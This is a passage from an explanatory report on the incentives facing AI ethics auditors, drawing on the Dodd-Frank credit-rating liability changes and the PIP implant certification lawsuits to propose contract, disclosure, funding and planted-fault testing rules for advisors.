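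The Aix court held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV's auditors should have noticed the missing purchases in November 2004. The highest court rejected that as contradictory and sent the question of how much TÜV owes to the appeal court in Lyon. Thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way in 2023. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the highest court again held in two 2024 rulings that a certifier could be liable if it should have made inspections that might have revealed the defect.

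Few of the women are likely to have read TÜV's certificate. They could sue anyway because French law lets people sue over harm caused by another's fault without meeting the Anglo-American tests of reliance, and because their injuries were physical. Courts in many countries protect people's health more readily than their money, so a patient harmed by a badly certified diagnostic AI would probably have a better claim than an applicant turned away by a badly audited hiring tool. The outcome also depends on the country. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV in 2017.

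### What happened when America raised the penalty for credit raters

American credit raters long defended themselves by arguing that a rating is an opinion, which the Constitution protects as free speech. Investors had to prove that a rater knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, so most cases never reached trial.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, passed after the financial crisis, reduced that protection. Investors now had to show only that the rater had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly. The act also repealed a rule that had shielded raters from liability as experts for errors in offering documents, the papers a company files when it sells securities to the public.

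The raters responded immediately by refusing to let companies include their ratings in those documents. The market for asset-backed securities, which bundle loans such as mortgages, froze. The SEC then suspended the requirement for that market. The new liability still applied to corporate bonds, but the raters avoided it by withholding their consent there too.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier to sue credit rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act, using data from 2006 to 2012. After the Act, the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade were 1.19 times as high, other things being equal. If 30 bonds in every 100 had such ratings before, about 34 would have them afterwards. The odds of a false warning, a low rating on a bond that didn't default within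 a year, were 1.84 times as high.

Investors also reacted less to bad news. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Investors' reaction to upgrades didn't change. All these effects were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which gave Moody's and S&P more future profit to protect.

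Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors sue raters over high grades for bonds that default, but nobody sues over low grades for companies that survive, so a rater can protect itself by grading everyone more harshly.

Higher liability would tempt AI advisors to warn about tools that are probably sound. Suppose an advisor loses $250,000 of business by warning about a sound tool, and $1 million in damages and lost business by clearing a faulty one. It saves money by warning whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 20%. If a new law raises the loss from clearing a faulty tool to $5 million, the threshold drops to just under 5%. Suppose the advisor examines 1,000 tools, of which 100 have a 30% chance of being faulty, 400 have a 6% chance and 500 have a 1% chance. The law would lead it to warn about 500 tools instead of 100, and about 376 of the 400 additional warnings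 would be about sound tools.

| | Clearing a faulty tool costs $1 million | Clearing a faulty tool costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 500 |
| Chance that a tool with a warning is faulty | 30% | 10.8% |
| Clean reports | 900 | 500 |
| Chance that a tool with a clean report is faulty | 3.2% | 1% |

Higher damages make clean reports more reliable but warnings less reliable. Employers who buy only cleared tools are safer, but advisors now warn about 446 sound tools, up from 70. If employers noticed that most warnings were groundless, they might start to ignore them.

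The evidence from Dodd-Frank is disputed. In *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam studied 1,180 rating events between 2003 and 2014. They found that downgrades became more informative after the Act for simple bonds, but did not change significantly for complex ones, which they defined as bonds whose issuer was a financial company, had many lines of business or operated in many places. They also cite Toscano (2020), who found that raters protecting their reputation gave more informative ratings, the opposite of what Dimitrov and colleagues found.

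The findings may conflict partly because the studies use different baselines. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period includes the financial crisis, when prices reacted most strongly to downgrades. Jankowitsch and colleagues treated the crisis separately and compared the years after the Act with the calmer years before the crash. But Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and saw no similar shift around the 2001 recession, so the crisis probably isn't the whole explanation.

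If the law did lead to harsher ratings, they had a downside. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies, which had the most to fear from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

For AI, the difference between simple and complex bonds may be the more useful result. Jankowitsch and colleagues argue that investigating a complex issuer costs more, so a modest rise in penalties doesn't make it worthwhile. By that reasoning, liability would improve an advisor's calculation of selection rates before it improved a judgment about whether a chatbot manipulates its users.

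### What a court could expect of an AI auditor

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but only for a small share of high-risk systems, such as some biometric tools and AI in products that already need outside certification. Hiring tools count as high-risk, but their developers assess them. A notified body under the Act must be independent of the developer, may not sell it consulting services, and must carry liability insurance unless its government takes on the liability. If the developer's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own.

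The Act doesn't give people harmed by a careless certificate a specific right to sue the certifier. Under the EU court's 2017 ruling on implants, whether they can sue depends on each country's law. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, apply to manufacturers, importers and some sellers, but not to certifiers as such. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have made it easier to sue developers and users, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

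American state and city laws focus on the audited company. New York City fines employers, and the Illinois penalties apply to developers. California will be able to remove an auditor from its register, but that doesn't compensate anyone. Someone who relied on an audit and wanted damages from the auditor would mostly have to use the general rules on negligent misstatement.

The court would then need a standard of care. In a professional negligence case, judges usually ask experts what a competent member of the profession would have done, but AI auditors have few settled methods. Judges can also find common practice inadequate. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most tugs at the time didn't carry them.

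The PIP case offers a more practical test. The French judges asked whether the auditors had followed up an obvious contradiction in records they had checked themselves, so the judges didn't have to decide how best to audit an implant factory. The hiring tool in the earlier example passed at a ratio of 0.95 with its jobs pooled but failed at 0.67 for the finance job. A court could ask whether the advisor had both figures in its files and reported only the first, whether the advisor followed its own stated method, and whether the summary that employers read disclosed what the advisor hadn't examined.

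Proving that an advisor's carelessness caused the loss would still be difficult. An employer would have to show that it would have rejected the tool if the report had been candid, and show how much it lost by using the tool. Causation was easy to prove in the Australian case because the councils would not have bought the notes without the AAA rating.

### Insurance

Most professional advisors buy professional liability insurance, which covers negligence but usually not proven fraud. This helps claimants, since a two-person consultancy with $200,000 in total can't pay a $3 million judgment. It also weakens the deterrent, because the insurer bears most of the loss. An advisor with a bad record may pay more for coverage or be refused it, but only if the insurer hears about the bad work.

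Another gap is that these policies normally cover only claims made while they are in force, no matter when the advisor did the work. TÜV first certified PIP in 1997, and the fraud came to light 13 years later. An AI advisory start-up that closed after five years, without paying to extend its cover, would leave a later claimant with nothing.

Some insurers are also limiting their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley's broader exclusion is more serious for auditors, because it was written for professional liability policies as well as those covering directors. An insurer that attached it to an AI auditor's policy could exclude most of the auditor's work from coverage.

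Governments haven't settled how far insurers may go in excluding AI from their policies. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges them to quickly approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require AI developers that win government contracts to have explicit cover for AI risks. That requirement would protect people harmed by the developer, but it doesn't extend to the auditor's own insurance.

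### Protecting good-faith auditors from lawsuits

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from being sued if they meet certain conditions. Supporters fear that without one, auditors will avoid the riskiest systems, much as credit raters kept their ratings out of offering documents. Auditors who find something embarrassing can also be sued for breach of confidence or misuse of a developer's system. A client can use the law against someone who gives a warning, as Apotex did when it threatened Nancy Olivieri over a drug trial.

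*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would have to follow established best practice to qualify, and the rules would have to avoid a liability gap, meaning harm that nobody has to pay for.

The main objection is that a safe harbour could also protect auditors who wrongly reassured people. It would stop developers from punishing candour by suing over unwelcome findings. But if it also stopped employers from suing over careless clean reports, little but reputation would restrain auditors, and outsiders seldom find out that an AI audit was wrong.

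Requiring best practice doesn't fully answer the objection, because much depends on who defines best practice. TÜV argued that professional standards required certifiers to do only periodic audits and sampling unless they knew of warning signs. The French courts held it liable anyway. TÜV might have escaped liability under a safe harbour that protected anyone who followed those standards. AI auditing standards are newer and looser, and developers help write some of them.

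Lawmakers could block developers from suing over good-faith criticism while letting people who relied on a careless clean report sue the auditor. The penalties would then be as one-sided as they were under Dodd-Frank, so some auditors would probably warn too often. Pressure from clients pushes the other way, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects company auditors. Such a body could penalise groundless warnings as well as false reassurance, whereas courts hear mostly from people hurt by clean reports.

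## Contract and disclosure terms that would make a finding believable

Advisors face damages or lost accreditation years after a bad finding. But the contract takes effect before testing begins, and its terms determine how easily a client can get the report it wants.

### Choosing the advisor

A client that picks its own advisor can pick a lenient one. This is easy to see in car emissions tests, because a station either passes a car or fails it. Studies reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* found that owners who could choose an inspector favoured lenient ones and were less likely to return to a station that had failed their car.

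Random assignment, as in Gujarat, takes the choice of firm away from the client. A pure lottery might send a voice-analysis tool to a firm that knows only credit scoring, so a draw from a short list of qualified firms would suit AI better. If one of five firms on the list is lenient, a random draw gives the client that firm 20% of the time. Letting the client reject one firm and draw again from the other four can double that chance to 40%.

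BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* points out that ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts, already lets a regulator or another outsider commission the work. A large employer could therefore commission an audit of a vendor's tool.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act to stop bond issuers from shopping for ratings. It had support from both parties, but Congress asked the SEC to study the problem instead. Three years later the study was still unfinished, according to a column by one of the Gujarat researchers, published by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. A client can also avoid an assignment rule by hiring a friendly consultant for a "responsible AI review", which the rule may not cover.

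### Who pays, and when

A client that pays for the report can deposit the whole fee with a neutral third party before the work starts. The advisor is paid on delivering the report, whatever it concludes, so the client can't hold back the last instalment to get a more favorable draft. The deposit ties up some of the client's cash, and the advisor still has a reason to please the client if it hopes to be hired again next year.

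For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that audit firms avoid depending on any one client. Other professions limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm that worked only for five leading AI developers, in equal shares, would get 20% of its fees from each, which exceeds either limit. It could reduce those shares by taking on consulting work, but that brings back the problem of cross-selling.

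The alternative is to change who pays.

| Who pays | What improves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Client, through a deposit | Client can't withhold the fee after a bad finding | Client decides whether to hire the advisor again |
| Pooled levy | No single client controls an advisor's income | Contributors may run the fund, or leave it |
| Regulator | Advisor works for the body that acts on the finding | Tight budgets, political pressure, and reluctance to expose the regulator's own mistakes |
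| Insurer | Insurer loses money on false reassurance and customers on false alarms | Insurer cares only about harm that leads to claims |
| Customers | Buyers usually want to know about faults | Each waits for another to pay, and existing users may prefer good news |

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* compares most of these options but recommends none, because there is little evidence on how they work. It does say that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and it calls insurers "natural principals for auditing services". Two of the paper's many listed contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, though the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily agree with every claim.

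*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million, into a shared fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

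The plan would start with voluntary funding from the developers' own industry body, which limits what the plan can achieve. Suppose five developers pay $20 million each and the fund divides the $100 million equally among ten assessors. If one developer leaves over a report, the assessor that wrote it loses $2 million of its $10 million. That is a smaller loss than losing its only client, but the same as losing one of five equal clients. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal.

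Customers could avoid that problem by paying for an audit together, but they struggle to organise. If an audit costs $60,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 200 employers, it is worth $200,000 in total, yet no employer would pay for it alone. An advisor could sell them subscriptions, but it would then have the same reason as the proxy advisor to keep its free verdict uninformative.

### Letting an insurer hire the advisor

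After the Enron scandal, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed a role for insurers in auditing. In *A proposed corporate governance reform* (Ronen, 2006), a company buys insurance that pays its shareholders if misstatements in its accounts cost them money. A reviewer examines the company, and the insurer quotes a premium for a given amount of cover. The company publishes both figures, so investors can treat a high premium as a warning before any scandal breaks. The insurer then appoints and pays the auditor. If the auditor objects to the accounts, the insurer withdraws the cover or renegotiates it.

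Ronen doubts that lawsuits alone can keep auditors honest. A client that gains enough from a clean opinion can raise the auditor's fee to cover the legal risk, which cancels the deterrent. An auditor who works for the insurer would be much harder to buy off, because one costly failure could lose the auditor every other job the insurer assigns.

This scheme would work badly for hiring tools. Suppose a faulty tool costs applicants $10 million, but so few of them find out and sue that claims total $200,000. The insurer then has a financial interest in only 2% of the harm. The scheme would work better for an AI agent that sends a company's money to the wrong account.

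Financial statement insurance has also been slow to spread. The Economist called it the "most elegant solution" in a 2014 article excerpted on NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014), but added that no insurer had offered it voluntarily. Cunningham's law review article *Choosing Gatekeepers* (2004) suggested letting companies experiment with it if their investors approved. Cunningham thought disclosure could resolve most of the legal obstacles, but was less sure how to keep insurers solvent if the whole system depended on them.

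AIUC puts AI agents through thousands of simulated attacks, certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then adds insurance, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. Its policies are issued through the insurer Beazley. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that the market can push AI companies towards better practice where regulation and voluntary promises fall short. That depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears, because a certifier that earns money on every policy and bears few of the losses would gain by passing weak systems. Technology companies can also avoid a strict insurer by buying an ordinary liability policy with an AI clause added and no assessment of their AI.

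### Who sets the questions

A client can get a favourable report by choosing a question that has a favourable answer. *Outsider Oversight* criticises the pymetrics audit because its "cooperative" format let the company help frame the auditors' questions.

A contract can set a minimum list of questions, written by someone other than the client, and let the advisor add to it. It can also require the advisor to file its tests and pass marks with a third party before seeing any data. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this kind of pre-registration. It also recommends letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the audit when they find something unexpected.

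An advisor who is free to follow up unexpected findings could run up a large bill. A reserve of, say, 15% of the fee, which the advisor may spend without asking the client, would limit the cost while still paying for some of that work. The questions also need to be precise. According to *Outsider Oversight*, auditors do better asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act than asking whether it is biased.

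Even if the contract stops a client from narrowing the question, the client can still withhold data. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, in line with financial auditing standards. If a vendor refused without good reason to supply its data on finance jobs, the report would state that the tool had not passed for finance jobs. Some refusals are justified, so the contract needs an arbitrator who can rule on them within days.

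### Who may end the contract

If an advisor mentions early that the results look bad, the client can end the contract before there is a report. To prevent this, the contract could say that once testing has begun, the client may leave only for listed reasons, such as a breach of confidentiality. A client that left early would still owe the full fee, and a notice of the termination would go on a public register.

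American listed companies already face a milder version of this requirement when they change auditors. They must disclose the change publicly and describe recent disagreements, and the outgoing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account.

These terms could leave a client stuck with an incompetent advisor for a few weeks, unless the arbitrator can also end the contract. They also don't cover exploratory phone calls, in which a client learns how strict an advisor is before signing. Random assignment handles those calls better, because the client doesn't know whom to call. A client could also delay until the advisor's time ran out, so the contract should set a date on which the advisor publishes whatever it has.

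### Who receives, edits and publishes the report

According to *Outsider Oversight*, HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its audit. The paper proposes a registry of audit results with at least a summary of each. If the advisor sends the report to the registry and the client's board on the same day, the client can't quietly shelve it.

The client should still see a draft, because advisors make mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving companies set times to correct facts and respond, and recording their objections so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. The company could publish a summary if the auditor attested that it was fair, and an arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over deletions.

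Some details should stay secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share* argues for as much openness as possible by default. The UK AISI, summarising that work, lists material that evaluators may reasonably withhold, such as details of chemical or biological hazards, test data, and methods for getting round a model's safeguards. A contract could adopt a similar list and forbid all other deletions, including those meant to spare the client embarrassment.

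Compulsory publication may make a client reluctant to look for faults. American regulation of audit firms offers a compromise. The national oversight board keeps some of its inspection criticisms private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. A year is too long for a hiring tool that rejects people every day, so its vendor might get 60 days, after which the registry would publish both the fault and the repair.

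A client can also mislead with a quotation, as HireVue did by inserting its own name into the auditor's verdict. The contract should let the client quote the conclusion only in full, including its limits.

### Other work for the same client

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, contains the best-known ban on cross-selling. It bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial information system design, valuations, internal audit work and several other services to the listed companies they audit. The ban is meant to make auditors less dependent on their clients and to stop auditors from checking their own work.

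The evidence for banning auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit is mixed. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that later had to correct their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Fees for two of the banned services, information systems and internal audit, had no significant positive link with corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditor more about the business. Corrections are an imperfect measure, though, because a company may never have to correct an error that its auditor helped to hide.

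Other studies reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* suggest that the hope of future work is a bigger problem. Financial audits were worse when the client seemed willing to buy other services later, and emissions stations with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed. New York City bans auditors from working for the company they audit, but the ban ends on the day of the report, so it doesn't address this incentive.

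Some researchers think disclosure is enough. *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* found some support for the view that independence improves the quality of companies' reported earnings, but concluded that compulsory fee disclosure had already achieved whatever regulation could. Professional investors may be able to use published fees well, but employers choosing a hiring tool have less practice at this. When pay consultants had to publish their fees, many boards switched to consultants with nothing to publish.

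Ronen objects that a ban can backfire, because an auditor who hasn't also done consulting for the client knows its systems less well and must rely more on what managers say. Ronen also points out that audit fees alone can be tempting enough, since Enron paid about $25 million a year for its audit. Cost is another concern. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the whole Act and found that its direct costs fell disproportionately on smaller companies, though they declined over time. A two-person ethics consultancy might not survive on audits alone.

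Firms also break or work around such rules. In 2019 the SEC alleged that PwC had broken the independence rules in 19 engagements for 15 companies, according to *Auditor Independence* (2024). After the Act, accounting firms' consulting income grew mainly through clients they didn't audit, as *Do Accounting Firm Consulting Revenues Affect Audit Quality* notes. That is legal, but a firm may still see an audit client as a future consulting client. Research by Erik Beardsley, reported in Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* (2018), suggests that some firms have returned to non-audit services partly because audits have become less profitable.

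A sensible clause for AI ethics work would bar the advisor and its affiliates from selling the client anything else between the first contract and one year after the report. The ban would cover promised work as well as current work. It should include affiliates because the apparent favours to Moody's and S&P's clients came through a separate part of the same group. Advisors who lack knowledge of the client's systems can get it through access rights.

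### Keeping private advice apart from public findings

Secrecy can be useful when the client wants the truth. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on technology policy, warned that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage companies from examining themselves rigorously. But it also concluded that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

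Private advice and public findings could come from separate engagements. In the private one, the advisor could write a blunt memo for the managers under full confidentiality. In return, the contract would forbid the client to mention the work to customers, regulators or the press, even to say that outside ethicists had reviewed the product. A client that cannot advertise the review has little reason to pay for reassurance. The ban would need an exception for the courts and for anything the law requires the client to report.

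Many clients will want one advisor to write two reports, a full one for the board and a shorter one for the public. This is reasonable if both give the same test results and reach the same verdict, and the public one includes every fact that would change a reader's decision. The board's version could add suggested repairs, security details and the names of the staff responsible. The same person should sign both reports and state that the two don't conflict.

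A weakness of the two-report design is that the advisor decides what would change a reader's decision, and the client will have its own views on that. An advisor may also soften both reports, knowing that blunt wording in the board's version may force blunt wording in the public one.

Hiring two advisors costs more but prevents an advisor from certifying repairs they recommended. One helps the client find and fix faults, and the other, who has no part in the repairs, checks the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes assurance as more constructive than auditing because assessors can look at processes as well as outcomes and work throughout development. That is a good way to improve a system, but someone else should certify the result. The checker also needs tests that the helper hasn't seen, because otherwise the client can pay the helper for advice on passing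 them.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Readers who are told only that a conflict exists can't tell how much to discount a finding, just as the guessers with the coin jar couldn't tell how much to discount the advice. "Other commercial relationships" in a report could mean $4,000 of staff training or $1.9 million of software work. If the audit cost $60,000, the training is a minor extra, while the software work is worth more than thirty times the audit fee.

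A disclosure would be more useful if it covered:

- **Fees.** Everything the client's group paid the advisor's group over the past three years, divided by type of work, with any bids still pending and the client's share of the advisor's income.
- **Previous advisors.** Who examined the system before, when they left and why, in their own words as well as the client's.
- **Questions excluded.** What the advisor didn't examine, and who asked for the omission.
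- **Access refused.** Which data, staff or systems the client withheld or supplied late.
- **Dissent.** Any disagreement within the advisor's team, and the client's objections to the draft.

The fees suggest how much the advisor had to lose (V in the earlier formula). The list of previous advisors exposes opinion shopping, at least when the client signed a contract with them. A careful employer can use the excluded questions and refused access to see where to ask for more. Researchers could also use fee records from many audits to check whether clients who pay more get more favorable findings, as Li and colleagues did with ESG ratings.

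The disclosure rule should cover payments of any size, since firms reorganise themselves to stay below a threshold. Advisors who don't want rivals to see their prices could report them in bands. Dissent is the hardest item to get, because junior staff may fear for their jobs and lawyers will want it deleted. An advisor might therefore report a disagreement without naming who disagreed. Even a perfect disclosure won't fix a bad audit. Few employers will read five pages of disclosure, so it should fit on one standard page at the front of the report.

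### The hiring-tool vendor's contract, before and after

In the earlier example, a vendor's tool recommends Black applicants at 86% of the rate for white applicants for warehouse jobs, 67% for finance jobs and 95% when the jobs are pooled. The vendor hires an advisor for $60,000.

| Decision | Usual contract | Rewritten contract |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Vendor chooses after a few calls | Registry draws from five qualified firms, with no veto |
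| Fee | Half on signing, half on approval of the report | $60,000 deposited beforehand, plus $9,000 in reserve |
| Questions | Agreed with the vendor and open to change | Results for each job, on a test plan lodged before the data arrive |
| Early ending | Vendor may leave with 14 days' notice | Listed reasons only, full fee due, public notice |
| Report | Goes to the vendor, which may publish extracts | Goes to the board and registry together, with quotations in full |
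| Other work | Allowed | None until a year after the report |

Under the usual contract, the advisor finds the 0.67 ratio for finance jobs in the third week and tells the vendor's product manager. The manager replies that the engagement was always about the tool as a whole and that a hundred applicants per group is a small sample. The manager also mentions that the company will soon need help with European rules. The advisor moves the finance result to a paragraph on "opportunities for further analysis" in the full report, which only the vendor receives. The public summary gives the pooled ratio of 0.95 and omits the finance result. Every figure in the summary is correct, and an employer hiring accountants buys the tool.

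Under the rewritten contract, the advisor finds the same ratio of 0.67 and the manager makes the same objection about sample size. The objection is fair, because with 30 Black and 45 white applicants recommended out of 100 each, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. The advisor uses the reserve to test another 300 finance applicants from each group. The tool recommends 96 Black applicants and 138 white ones, so the ratio across all 400 per group is 126 to 183, or 0.69. With the larger sample, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

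The vendor has 60 days to fix the tool or stop selling it for finance jobs. It chooses to stop, and the registry publishes a pass for warehouse jobs, a fail for finance jobs, and the vendor's decision. The accountants' employer looks for another tool. A warehouse company can trust the warehouse pass more because it can see that the same advisor was willing to fail the tool for finance jobs.

The stricter contract would lose the vendor some sales, so it would accept the terms only if a large customer, an insurer or a law required them. The vendor could also test the tool privately and drop finance jobs before applying for the audit. If it then stops selling the tool for those jobs, the prospect of an audit has done some good. If it keeps selling the tool to finance employers without mentioning the missing test, only people who read the list of excluded questions will benefit from it.

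### Testing advisors with planted faults

Better contract and disclosure terms don't show whether an advisor is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and that funders could measure how often auditors agree. Auditors may often disagree. Food safety inspectors judge restaurants by a written health code, yet one study in *Outsider Oversight* found that inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply it. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

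Disguised jobs with planted faults, as suggested earlier, would show which advisors are right. The jobs should come in pairs, using systems that are identical except for a fault in one. Without the sound copies, an advisor that warns about everything would get a perfect score. Suppose one advisor catches 18 of 20 faulty systems and warns about 2 of 20 sound ones, while another catches 19 faulty systems and warns about 15 sound ones. The second catches more faults but is much less useful to an employer.

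Advisors would also give the tester their raw results before the client sees a draft. If the fault appears in the raw results but not in the report, the problem is the advisor's candour rather than their skill.

The tester can also measure how the prospect of more work affects advisors by having half of the pretend clients, chosen at random, hint at a large follow-on contract. Suppose advisors hide or miss 10% of faults without the hint and 30% with it. With 40 faulty systems in each group, that 20-point gap would be a little over twice its standard error of about 9 points, which is good but not overwhelming evidence. Eighty audits at $60,000 each would cost $4.8 million. Spread over 20 firms, they would produce only four results per firm, enough to judge the industry but not to rank the firms. Planting several faults in each system would produce more data, although a team that misses one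 fault may miss the others for the same reason.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could be a suitable host for planted-fault tests of advisors. It has launched a programme that evaluates AI models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme tests models rather than advisors, but an agency that can keep test data secret could probably keep a planted fault secret too.

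Posing as a client would be harder than it was for the GAO, which mostly needed paperwork, because an AI advisor may interview engineers, inspect years of records and look up the company. A real vendor could volunteer its name and systems and tell only one or two of its staff about the test. This wouldn't work for the leading developers, because every evaluator knows who they are and nobody could build a convincing imitation of their models. Advisors would also have to agree when they register that some of their jobs will be tests, which would avoid the complaint Coast made about being deceived.

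Advisors who know that any client might be a test would probably be more careful with all of them. That improvement would be welcome, but it would make it hard to estimate from the tests how accurate advisors were before testing began. Advisors might also learn which faults testers usually plant and neglect the rest, so testers would need to keep changing the faults.

Planting works best for clear-cut faults, such as a privacy filter that someone has switched off. It does not help with disputed questions, such as whether a companion chatbot exploits lonely users, because the tester would have to settle the question before planting anything. An advisor's score on planted faults would therefore be weak evidence of its judgment on disputed questions.
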